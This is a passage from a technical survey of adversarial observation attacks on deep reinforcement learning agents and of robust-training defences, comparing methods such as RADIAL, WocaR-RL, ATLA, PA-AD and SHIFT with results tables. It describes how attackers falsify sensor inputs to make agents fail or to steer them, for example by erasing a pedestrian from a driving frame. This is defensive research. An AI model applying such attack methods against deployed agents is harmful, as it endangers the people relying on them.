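$$w(s) = \max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

which measures how much the choice of action matters there. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found the highest weights when the ball was close to the agent's paddle.

### Three actions and three penalties

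Suppose an agent can choose between actions with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, and the interval bounds allow a false observation to move each value by up to 3 in either direction. The ranges are 7 to 13 for the best action, 6.9 to 12.9 for the near-equal one and −1 to 5 for the bad one. If the agent took the best action, the two penalties compare as follows:

| | Near-equal action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
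| Gap to the best action | 0.1 | 8 |
| Overlap, including RADIAL's margin | 5.95 | 2 |
| RADIAL penalty (gap × overlap) | about 0.6 | 16 |
| Lead over the best action, for the SA-DQN hinge | 5.9 | −2 |

The hinge counts only the strongest competing action, so the near-equal action sets it at 5.9 and the bad action has no effect. RADIAL's penalty is about 27 times larger for the bad action than for the near-equal one. But the bad action's range ends at 5 and the best action's begins at 7, so no permitted observation can rank the bad action first. The bad action's penalty of 16 comes entirely from the margin. RADIAL's penalty therefore mainly widens a gap that is already safe and puts very little pressure on the near-equal action, the only one an attacker might be able to induce.

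If the gap is $d$ and false observations can move each Q-value by up to $r$, the same formula gives a penalty of zero when $r \le d/4$. Reducing $r$ from 3 to 2 is enough for the bad action, but $r$ would have to fall to 0.025 for the near-equal action.

WocaR-RL behaves differently here because it gives each state a single weight. The best and worst actions differ by 8, so the smoothness penalty has a weight of 8 for every change of action in this state, including a change to the near-equal action. If the third action were worth 9.8 instead of 2, the weight would fall to 0.2. The method rescales its weights during training, but the state with the bad action would still get the larger weight. WocaR-RL therefore protects a state lightly only when all its actions are worth about the same.

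Value weighting therefore lets a targeted attacker exploit changes of action that don't lower the victim's return. For example, a car might be able to reach its destination by two equally fast roads, one of which passes a shop whose owner is paying the attacker. RADIAL's penalty would barely discourage the car from letting a false observation determine which road it takes. WocaR-RL's worst-case value wouldn't fall, because both roads earn the same reward. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result, and a trained agent may resist such attacks better than its penalty requires.

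Some measurements suggest that training against only costly changes of action can also leave an attacker little ability to cause other changes. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated how often they could prove that no attack with a budget of 1/255 would change the agent's action. On Pong, they could do so for 89.4 percent of frames with RADIAL-DQN and 100 percent with SA-DQN, though both agents won every game by 21 points under attack. RADIAL-DQN had thus left unprotected some choices that didn't affect the score. But its figure was 98.1 percent on BankHeist, 99.8 percent on Freeway and 99.4 percent on RoadRunner, where SA-DQN's was only 60.2 percent. An attacker with that budget would have had few chances to change RADIAL-DQN's actions in those three games, whatever the aim.

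Small differences in action value also matter when an attack continues for a long time. If an attacker induces an action that is 0.1 worse at every step, the losses can add up to $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.99. In the example, that is the entire value of the best action. RADIAL's penalty doesn't account for this accumulation because it uses ordinary Q-values and is computed one state at a time. WocaR-RL's worst-case value includes these losses, so it leaves less room than RADIAL for an attacker whose changes are each slightly harmful.

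### Results against attackers who want failure

In the first tests of RADIAL-DQN, agents trained for a budget of 1/255 faced an untargeted gradient attack with ten search steps per frame. At 3/255, three times the training budget, RADIAL-DQN scored 39,560 on RoadRunner, compared with 20,170 for SA-DQN and 0 for an ordinary DQN agent. On BankHeist, the three agents scored 1,348, 1,213 and 0. RADIAL-DQN trained in 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware, partly because it used plain interval bounds. SA-DQN trained with the same bounds scored 0 on BankHeist even without an attack, which supports the claim that preventing every change of action can make training needlessly hard.

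Oikarinen and colleagues used the maximal action difference attack on the simulated robots. With an attack budget of 0.075, the two-legged walker earned a return of 4,475 when trained with RADIAL-PPO, 3,264 with SA-PPO and 1,283 with ordinary PPO. On the half-cheetah, with a budget of 0.15, RADIAL-PPO earned 4,009, slightly less than SA-PPO's 4,173.

Stronger attacks soon lowered the Atari scores. On Pong at a budget of 5/255, RADIAL-DQN won by 21 points in its original test, but it lost by 17.7 points on average when Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) used 30 search steps instead of ten in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*. They also point out that attacks that try only to stop the agent from choosing its best action may move it to one that is almost as good. RADIAL-DQN permits exactly those changes, so such a test can overstate its robustness.

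Wu and Vorobeychik instead searched for false observations that lead to low-value actions and trained agents on those observations. They started from RADIAL-DQN and raised the perturbation budget in stages. Their best Pong agent still won by 21 points at a budget of 25/255.

PA-AD, the attack that learns which action to aim for at each step, was more damaging on RoadRunner. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports that at a budget of 3/255, PA-AD cut RADIAL-DQN's score from 39,102 to 1,366, while the most damaging of five other attacks cut it to 9,808. At 1/255, the budget the agent was trained for, it still scored 38,214 under PA-AD. The collapse at 3/255 therefore mainly shows how RADIAL fails beyond its training budget, rather than a failure at what it was built to do.

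Liang and colleagues compared the methods under PA-AD in 2022. These are the average returns:

| Task | Budget | Ordinary agent | SA-DQN or SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3/255 | −19.0 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | 3/255 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 3/255 | 102 | 489 | 508 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | 3/255 | 203 | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 160 | 856 | 1,439 | 2,579 |
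| Walker | 0.05 | 804 | 1,042 | 1,395 | 2,722 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.15 | −356 | 2,512 | 2,674 | 4,269 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.15 | −2,580 | −1,296 | 1,544 | 3,164 |

RADIAL did better than smoothness regularisation on all four robots but clearly worse on Pong and RoadRunner, so weighting by ordinary Q-values was not a reliable improvement. WocaR-RL had the highest return in every row. Adding its state weights to SA-PPO made SA-PPO more robust on all four robots, which is the most direct evidence that smoothness regularisation works better when it accounts for where reward is at stake. Most of WocaR-RL's advantage came from the worst-case values. WocaR-RL took 18 hours to train on an Atari game, about as long as RADIAL.

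The methods' ranking depends on the attack and on who trains the agents. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) later compared RADIAL-PPO with WocaR-PPO under two attacks that do not plan ahead. Under both attacks, RADIAL-PPO kept more return on two of four robot tasks and less on the other two.

None of these experiments tested whether an attacker can steer an agent into behaviour of the attacker's choosing, because even PA-AD chose its target actions to lower the return. No such test appears to have been published for SA-DQN or RADIAL-DQN. This gap matters more for RADIAL-DQN, whose penalty is designed to allow some changes of action, than for an SA-DQN agent whose every action is provably fixed.

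### When a costless change is harmless

A defender of value weighting can accept all of this and still argue that an attack doesn't matter if it doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the agent is still doing its job, and a designer who wanted more should have put it in the reward. This argument works for Pong, where how the paddle moves doesn't matter as long as the agent wins. An attacker who makes the paddle twitch while the ball is far away has achieved nothing worth preventing.

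The view that only changes of action that reduce the reward need preventing holds when the reward covers everything that the designer and other affected people care about. A reward for reaching a destination quickly usually doesn't. If an attacker makes a car take an equally fast road past a shop, the car loses no time, but its passenger has not agreed to be an advertising target. Another attacker could choose an equally fast route that takes the car to a place where someone is waiting to rob it.

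Safe reinforcement learning, for example, measures harm separately from reward. An agent receives reward for its task and a *cost* whenever it breaks a safety rule, and training maximises the reward while keeping the cost below a limit. The rules often forbid the most rewarding behaviour. A robot rewarded for running fast, for instance, could get more reward by ignoring its speed limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, tested an attacker that chooses false observations to *increase* the victim's reward. The victim was a four-legged running robot trained with smoothness regularisation. At an attack budget of 0.025, the robot's average reward rose from 700 to 724, while its safety cost rose from 0.7 to 123. The maximal action difference attack was much less effective at causing safety violations in agents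 without robust training, apparently because a robot that runs badly also stays away from danger.

Smoothness regularisation did help on a simulated car with a similar task. With a budget of 0.05, the same attack raised the cost to 184 without robust training and to about 12 with it. Liu and colleagues did not test RADIAL or WocaR-RL, but the formulas suggest a problem. If $Q$ measured only reward, an unsafe action that brought more reward than the one the agent took would have a $Q_{\text{diff}}$ of zero, so RADIAL's penalty would not cover it. Including the safety cost in the Q-value would fix this, but only for harms that the designer had thought of and could measure.

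An attacker may not need to know the safety rules. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task to practise in, but no access to the victim's network. From these, the attacker learned a stand-in for the victim's policy, a model of how actions change the next observation, and a rough measure of which states a safe controller avoids. It then searched for false observations that it predicted would steer the victim towards those states. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, it caused more safety violations than any other attack with the same access. Smoothness regularisation reduced the violations. Adversarial training, in which the agent learns while under attack, protected only some controllers in the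 version tested.

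## The view that training against the worst attacker covers the rest

By 2020, training under attack had a poor record. It had left the simulated hopper earning almost no reward even without an attack. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier training had used attackers that were too weak, and proposed training the victim against the strongest attacker the attack budget allows.

The argument for this is short. Write $J(\pi\circ\nu)$ for the victim's expected return under the attacker $\nu$, and let $\nu^*$ be the permitted attacker that makes this return lowest. Then, for every permitted attacker $\nu$,

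$$J(\pi\circ\nu^*) \le J(\pi\circ\nu).$$

The designer doesn't have to predict which attack will come, because an agent with a return of 3,000 under $\nu^*$ gets at least 3,000 under random sensor noise, an attacker with a smaller budget, or one who attacks only occasionally. The permitted attackers normally include one who leaves the observations unchanged, so the clean return is also at least 3,000.

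Supporters add that an agent may need to react less sharply to false observations and also change its plans, for example by avoiding the route near the bomb. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) makes the same point with the example of a short, narrow bridge that an agent should avoid in fog. An agent learns to be this cautious only if it experiences in training the harm that poor visibility can cause.

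### Why the worst attack can be learned

With the victim's policy fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. If the attacker shows $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\, p(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $p$ describes the original environment. The attacker earns the negative of the victim's reward, plus a large penalty for any observation outside $B(s)$, so breaking the budget never pays. The next state depends only on the true state and the attacker's choice, which makes this an ordinary Markov decision process. Such a process has a policy that is optimal from every state, so a single attacker is the worst one wherever the episode begins.

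The attacker doesn't need to see inside the victim's network, because it can learn from the results of its attacks. Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train an attacker that outputs a change to the observation, which the algorithm clips to fit the budget. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attacker because a neural network may not find the true optimum.

The learned attacker was still much stronger than earlier attacks. The best attack of 2020 reduced the return of an ordinary four-legged robot, the ant, to 268 and that of the half-cheetah to 489. The learned attacker reduced them to −872 and −660 by making the robots run backwards. Backward running is a specific behaviour, but the attacker found it only because these robots earn reward for moving forward.

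### Training victim and attacker in turn

The victim's problem is harder because several true states can produce the same false observation, so the victim may not be able to identify its state from one observation. Even against a fixed attacker, it faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the best policy may depend on earlier observations and actions. For the small grid with traps, Zhang and colleagues used a specialised solver to find a policy with eight memory states that avoided almost all the harm.

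Such solvers can't handle a simulated robot, so they used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Their training method is called ATLA, for "alternating training with learned adversaries". Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker stays fixed and falsifies the victim's observations for a batch of steps.
2. PPO updates the victim to earn more reward despite the false observations.
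3. The victim stays fixed while the attacker tries out false observations on it for another batch.
4. PPO updates the attacker to reduce the victim's reward.

For each method and robot, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents. They subjected each agent to six types of attack, some with many different settings, and recorded its lowest average return. These are the results for the median agent:

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA without memory | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty |
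|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Half-cheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse than SA-PPO on all four robots, although the accompanying text describes it as better on the hopper and walker. Memory helped, but on the ant most of the improvement came from adding a smoothness penalty. Later comparisons generally use the version with both memory and the penalty, under the name ATLA. If such an agent turned out to resist steering, the reason might be the smoothness penalty, which doesn't depend on the attacker's aim.

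### When a stronger attacker turned up

The inequality protects the victim only if training finds $\nu^*$ or an attacker close to it. Within months of ATLA, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduced PA-AD, in which a director chooses which way to shift the victim's policy and an actor computes the false observation to produce that shift.

In theory, this division of labour does not weaken the attack. With a given budget, an attacker can turn the victim's policy into any policy in a certain set. The paper proves that at least one of the most damaging policies lies on the outer edge of this set, where the attacker can push no further in the same direction. The director therefore needs to learn only the direction. In an Atari game, it chooses among at most 18 actions instead of among all permitted images.

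PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the training attacker. The next table compares the two methods under PA-AD and under the earlier learned attacker:

| Robot | ATLA, earlier attacker | ATLA, PA-AD | PA-ATLA, earlier attacker | PA-ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

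The ant agent trained with ATLA kept a return of 3,765 under the kind of attacker it had trained with, but only 220 under PA-AD with the same budget, so alternating training had clearly not exposed it to the worst attack. PA-ATLA recovered much of the lost return, and its agents also performed well against three simpler attacks.

The PA-ATLA hopper, however, earned 2,521 under PA-AD, the supposedly stronger attacker, and only 1,529 under the earlier one. In theory both attackers search for the same worst case, so at least one fell far short of it. The hopper seems to have learned to resist PA-AD in particular.

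A learned attacker can also fail almost completely. On Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 of the pixel range, an ordinary DQN agent still won by 20 points under the earlier learned attacker but lost by 21 under PA-AD. Training against the earlier attacker would have been little better than training with random noise in this case.

Alternation has its own difficulties because each side learns against an opponent that is about to change. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that it roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. It also makes old experience hard to reuse, because that experience came from a different opponent. One way to avoid these problems is to calculate the attacks against a frozen, previously trained policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) does this to train agents that must reach their destinations without colliding. It mixes the resulting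 false observations into part of each training batch and adds two smoothness penalties. The training is simpler, but attacks designed for the old policy may not be the worst ones for the new agent.

Nakanishi and colleagues instead do without a separately trained attacker. Whatever the victim gains, the attacker loses, so the value to the attacker of showing $\hat s$ is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big],$$

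where $Q$ is the victim's expected return under continued attack. The victim's own value estimates are therefore enough to work out which observations would hurt it most. Their method also penalises the imagined attacker for straying too far from a random choice among the permitted observations. This saves a second round of learning, but it works only because the attacker's reward is the exact negative of the victim's. An estimate of how well the arm will close the window doesn't contain the value of opening it.

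### Training against regret

Preparing for the worst case can make an agent too cautious. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore minimise *regret*, which they define as the victim's expected return without an attack minus its expected return with one. Finding the attacker that causes the most regret is as hard as finding the one that causes the lowest return, so they use an approximation. If the agent observes $o$ and takes action $a=\pi(o)$, its approximate regret is

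$$\rho(o) = R(o,a) - \min_{s\in B(o)} R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(o')\big].$$

The first two terms compare the reward the agent would get if the observation were true with the lowest reward it could get if the observation were false. The last term adds the expected regret from the next observation, $o'$, onwards. A car that keeps its distance from other vehicles has low regret, because a small error in their observed positions does not cause a crash. Training with this formula does not require an attacker.

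Low regret alone doesn't make a good agent, because one that earns the same poor reward everywhere has no regret. For agents with a short list of actions, Belaire and colleagues therefore train another policy that weighs regret against ordinary value. They also apply regret to PPO. A third version does train against attackers, starting with a random one and adding more capable ones in stages.

On a simulated highway, a learned attacker cut a RADIAL-trained agent's score from 28.6 to 2.4 and a WocaR-trained agent's score from 21.5 to 6.2. The regret-trained PPO agent's score fell only from 21.0 to 20.6.

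A second highway test helps explain this success. The attacker struck only at moments it judged important. It changed the RADIAL agent's action in only 5 percent of attempts, yet the agent scored 4.2, where about 22 was normal. It changed the action of the regret-based agent trained in stages in 60 percent of attempts, and that agent still scored 20.1. The regret-based agent avoids situations where a wrong action would do much harm, so it can be misled often and still score well. Changing its actions therefore does little for an attacker who only wants a crash, but it may be enough for one who wants the car to change lanes. Belaire and colleagues tested only attacks meant to lower the return.

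Belaire and colleagues also argue that agents like PA-ATLA's resist only the attacker they trained against. As evidence, they report that random noise cut a PA-ATLA half-cheetah's return from 6,289 to 3,414. However, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports a return of 6,215 under random noise with the same budget of 0.15. Belaire and colleagues found a similar drop for the hopper, but they tested it at twice the budget used in the earlier experiments. The PA-ATLA hopper's low return under the older learned attacker is better evidence for their point.

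### Choosing a policy after deployment

The inequality guarantees a minimum return against weaker attackers, but that minimum may be far below what a less cautious agent would earn. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, therefore train several policies and let the agent choose among them while it is in use.

They try to collect *non-dominated* policies during training. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker, in which case keeping it adds nothing. The algorithm starts with one policy. It then repeatedly searches for a new policy and an attacker, chosen so that the new policy beats the best existing one against that attacker by as much as possible, until it has enough policies. The attacker need not be the most damaging one overall.

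During deployment, the agent picks a policy at random for each episode and observes the total reward. Policies that have earned more become more likely to be picked. The algorithm divides each observed reward by the probability of picking that policy, so that rarely tried policies are not at a disadvantage.

With five policies, the walker earned 5,803 under PA-AD, compared with 2,722 for WocaR-RL. The ant earned 4,312, compared with 3,164. The gains on the hopper and half-cheetah were smaller than the variation between episodes. Training took about twice as long as with PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL.

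The agent needed up to 800 episodes to settle on the best policy. Liu and colleagues prove that its average shortfall over $T$ episodes, compared with the best fixed choice among $K$ policies, is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and each reward lies between 0 and 1. For five policies and 800 episodes, this comes to a fifth of the highest possible return. They also prove that a small collection is not always enough. In one family of problems with just two states and two actions, any collection of fewer than $2^H$ policies falls short of the best possible response to some attacker by at least 0.25.

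Choosing by observed reward does little against an attacker who wants something other than the agent's failure. If a false observation sends a car past a shop without slowing it down, every policy it fools earns the same reward as before. Hussenot and colleagues even raised a victim's score by steering it towards a better player's policy. Under such an attack, an agent that chooses by reward would favour the policy that was easiest to steer. An attacker who needs to succeed only once can also do so before the 800 episodes are over.

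### Strongest at doing what?

All these methods rank attackers by how much they reduce the victim's return. Suppose a car normally earns 100. One attacker makes it crash, for a return of −50, and another makes it drive past the shop, for a return of 98. The first ranks as much stronger, but only the second achieves what the shop's owner wants. Even if training raises the car's return under the first attacker to 90, the second may still succeed, because a return of 98 already satisfies the inequality.

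Even the ranking of attack methods can change with the aim. *RAT* tests both the earlier learned attacker and PA-AD, this time rewarded for a specific behaviour. The victims were robot arms without robust training, and the attackers tried to make them move an object far from its intended position. Across eight tasks, the earlier learned attacker succeeded in 11 to 100 percent of episodes and PA-AD in at most 4.5 percent, although PA-AD had lowered returns more on three of the four ordinary walking and running robots. The arms were also trained with a different algorithm from those robots, so the change of aim may not explain the whole reversal, but PA-AD is clearly not the strongest attacker for every purpose.

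### Training against a targeted attacker

The natural reply is to keep the method and change the attacker's reward from $-R$ to $R_{\text{adv}}$. This is mathematically valid because the attacker's problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process.

*RAT* tests two such methods. RAT-ATLA alternates between training the victim and training a targeted attacker. The attacker pushes the victim towards a behaviour learned from preferences between pairs of short recordings. A program generated these preferences using the true reward of the attacker's task. RAT-WocaR estimates the reward of the behaviour a targeted attacker would aim for and trains the victim to keep that reward low, without training an attacker.

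The finished agents faced the targeted attack, PA-AD and the earlier learned attacker, for 100 episodes each. These are the average returns under the targeted attack, followed by the published averages over all three attacks:

| Task | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | 874; 668 | 774; 607 | 469; 545 | 491; 497 |
| Unlock a door | 477; 615 | 525; 559 | 393; 385 | 398; 389 |
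| Open a tap | 442; 465 | 1,223; 1,541 | 610; 522 | 438; 466 |
| Close a tap | 1,048; 947 | 1,369; 2,052 | 1,362; 825 | 661; 538 |

Training against the targeted attacker helped on both door tasks, but on both tap tasks RAT-ATLA earned less than ATLA under that attack. RAT-WocaR had the highest average on both tap tasks, although under the targeted attack it beat ATLA by only seven points at closing the tap. Some published averages for ATLA and PA-ATLA are slightly lower than the averages of their individual scores. For example, ATLA's scores for locking a door average 560, not the published 545. Correcting these errors doesn't change the ranking.

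These figures are weak evidence about steering because they measure only the victim's return, not how often the attacker got the behaviour it wanted. The experiments also lack clean returns, so a low score could reflect a poor agent rather than a successful attack. Most of the scores look low compared with Yamabe and colleagues' tests on similar tasks for a simulated arm, where a policy that could open a window scored about 4,500. The training algorithms may also differ, since the retrained victims used soft actor-critic according to the text, while ATLA's label includes PPO.

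A better experiment could settle whether this training stops the attacker it prepares for, but the designer would still have to guess the attacker's aim. Training a robot arm against an attacker who wants the window open doesn't prepare it for one who wants it to knock over a glass. The designer could add attackers with other aims, but the training would still cover only the aims the designer thought of.

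The alternative is to prepare for every aim at once. Let $d_\pi$ describe how often the victim visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. If the attacker's reward can be anything between −1 and 1, the most that an attack $\nu$ can gain for any aim is

$$\max_{|R_{\text{adv}}|\le 1}\big[J_{\text{adv}}(\pi\circ\nu)-J_{\text{adv}}(\pi)\big] = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}\big(d_{\pi\circ\nu},\,d_\pi\big).$$

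The formula no longer includes the victim's own reward. A designer who doesn't want to guess the attacker's goal therefore has to keep all of the victim's behaviour under attack close to its normal behaviour. Smoothness regularisation tries to do this one action at a time.

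## The view that robust training covers only the attacks it anticipates

The designer of a robust agent must decide before training which false observations an attacker may show. For game-playing agents, the usual choice is any image in which no pixel differs from its true value by more than 1/255 of its range. Training methods that use smoothness penalties, worst-case values or learned attackers all work within a limit like this. Sceptics point out that an attacker has no reason to respect the limit. They argue that training makes an agent resist one type of false image, and that an attacker can switch to another, whether to make the agent fail or to control what it does.

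### Where the guarantees end

Suppose the designer trained the agent for the perturbation set $B(s)$, but the attacker chooses false observations from a different set, $C(s)$. The steering bound from Theorem 5 then depends on how far the agent's action probabilities can move over $C(s)$. Training reduced this distance only over $B(s)$, so over $C(s)$ it may be as large as 1, in which case the bound rules out nothing, whatever the attacker's goal. Action certificates and the minimum return under the worst permitted attacker also hold only for observations in $B(s)$.

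Raising the budget until $B(s)$ includes the new attack often doesn't work. For example, an attacker might shift a game screen sideways by one pixel. A player would barely notice, but where a bright object meets a dark background, some pixels change by most of their range. A budget large enough to permit the shift would also permit almost any other image, and an agent that acted the same across such a large set would have to ignore the screen. To cover the shift, the designer needs a set with a different shape, such as all small shifts of the true image.

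### Tilted, blurred and brightened games

Most of the experimental evidence for this view comes from Ezgi Korkmaz. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) tested agents trained with SA-DDQN, a version of SA-DQN that uses a refined form of Q-learning. On RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, an attack within the training budget of 1/255 changed the agents' actions. Korkmaz describes this as overcoming a certified defence, but it doesn't contradict any proof, because a certificate applies to one frame and the training penalty does not produce one for every frame, as Oikarinen and colleagues found on RoadRunner.

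The smallest image changes that succeeded against ordinary agents contained a lot of fine speckle, while those that succeeded against SA-DDQN agents were smoother and varied more gradually across the image. Robust training had apparently shifted the agents' sensitivity towards broad changes, such as a change in brightness.

Korkmaz also set each pixel to zero in turn and measured how much value the agent would lose by acting on the altered image. On Pong, the ordinary agent's losses were as spread out as if about 2,500 pixels mattered equally. The losses of the robustly trained SA-DDQN agent were as concentrated as if only about four did. These figures describe how sensitivity was distributed across pixels, not how large it was, so they do not show that the SA-DDQN agent was easier to attack.

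Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, then tested changes that require no knowledge of the agent. The experiment applied six ordinary image edits to the screen while the agents played. On BankHeist, for example, the rotation was 1.4 degrees and the shift was one pixel in each direction. The table gives the percentage of the score lost, where 100 means that the agent fell to the lowest score the game allows:

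| Change to the image | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97 | 88 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression artefacts | 98 | 96 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Perspective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Blurring | 98 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 81 | 90 |
| Rotation | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
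| Shift | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Apart from SA-DDQN's resistance to blurring on BankHeist, robust training gave almost no protection. But these figures do not support Korkmaz's stronger claim that robust training makes agents *more* fragile than ordinary training, because the edits were strong enough to ruin the ordinary agents' performance too, so the two kinds of agent cannot be ranked by fragility.

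The stronger claim rests on tests that varied the strength of the edits. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made a robustly trained agent collapse but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one. The collapse at 3.1 is surprising because, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, that change is barely outside a budget of 3/255. In tests by Liang and colleagues, SA-DQN still won Pong by almost 19 points on average against the worst changes PA-AD could find within that budget. The results may differ because agents from different training runs vary a lot.

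*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later applied four of Korkmaz's edits to Pong and Freeway, with mixed results. SA-DQN did better than an ordinary DQN agent in five of the eight cases, though by only one or two points in three of them. It did worse in two cases and equally badly in one. After a change in brightness and contrast on Pong, SA-DQN won by 11 points and the ordinary agent lost by 21. After a one-pixel shift, both lost by 21. The evidence that robust training fails to carry over to other image changes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

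The two groups also disagree about how visible the edits are. Korkmaz used a measure of image similarity designed to match human judgement, and several edits scored as less noticeable than standard attack noise. Sun and colleagues reply that a person can easily see some of them, including the 3-degree rotation Korkmaz used on Pong. Visibility may not matter much for an agent that runs without human supervision.

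None of these edits can steer an agent, because the attacker doesn't adapt them to the action they want the agent to take next. A tilted screen makes the agent lose at Pong, but the attacker can't choose how it moves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) calculated a faint pattern from a single frame and added it to every frame of another episode. In several cases, the pattern pushed the agent towards the same action in many different frames, which is closer to steering but still far from controlling a whole behaviour. Korkmaz also reports that robustly trained agents share some sensitive patterns with ordinary agents, so an attacker might be able to find a useful pattern without access to the victim.

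This overlap and the finding that robust training moves an agent's sensitivity elsewhere can both be true if training removes some weaknesses, leaves others and creates new ones. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, again found the sensitive areas of SA-DDQN agents in different places, and their sensitivity varied more sharply from frame to frame on RoadRunner and Freeway. In the pixel tests on BankHeist, however, part of the pattern was similar in both kinds of agent.

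### Changing what the image shows

Sun and colleagues built an attack, called SHIFT, that changes what a frame shows about the state of the game, such as where the ball is relative to the paddle in Pong. Rotating the frame does not change this. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic image in small steps. The model learns from normal play what the next frame could plausibly look like. During an attack, SHIFT guides the model towards a plausible frame that will lead the victim to choose an action with a low value in the true state.

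One version, SHIFT-O, bases each false frame on what has really happened. In a driving simulator, it can remove a pedestrian from a crossing while leaving the rest of the street much the same. SHIFT-I bases each frame on the false frames before it, so the victim sees a consistent but imaginary sequence of events. For example, the car may appear to have passed the crossing while it is still approaching.

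Smoothness regularisation can't defend against such an attack, because a car has to act differently when it sees a pedestrian than when the road is clear. The designer can require steady actions only across images that call for the same action, and SHIFT is built to produce images that call for a different one.

Sun and colleagues tested three agents with robust training: SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, a newer method that trains Q-values against a stricter measure of error. They also tested DP-DQN and DMBP, which use diffusion models of their own to reconstruct the true image before the agent acts. The table shows average scores when the attack could change every frame, with SHIFT-O first and SHIFT-I second:

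| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 13,500 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0; −21.0 | 1.2; 12.2 | 0; 0 | 9.8; 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0; −20.8 | 19.4; 19.4 | 480; 0 | 5.4; 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0; −21.0 | 20.2; 20.2 | 120; 0 | 5.2; 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8; −21.0 | 10.2; 15.0 | 1,100; 260 | 0.9; 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6; −21.0 | 21.8; 10.6 | 220; 0 | 18.8; 4.8 |
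| DMBP | −14.0; −20.6 | 22.0; 19.2 | 240; 0 | 20.8; 6.2 |

Robust training made almost no difference on Pong and little on RoadRunner. Under attack in the driving simulator, all three robustly trained agents scored lower than the ordinary agent, although Sun and colleagues do not report how well these agents drove when not attacked.

Freeway seems to be the exception, with SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN scoring around 20 under SHIFT, but these scores may come from agents that have stopped responding to traffic. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), the paper that introduced DP-DQN, notes that an agent can score about 21 on Freeway by always moving forward, whatever is on the screen. WocaR-DQN fell back on this behaviour under large perturbations, and its score rose when the attack budget increased from 3/255 to 15/255.

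SHIFT also shows that the usual budget is a poor measure of how much an image changes. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, SHIFT-O's Freeway images scored 0.999, while PA-AD's images with a budget of 15/255 scored 0.589. Removing one small object changes a few pixels a lot, while PA-AD can change every pixel on the screen by a limited amount.

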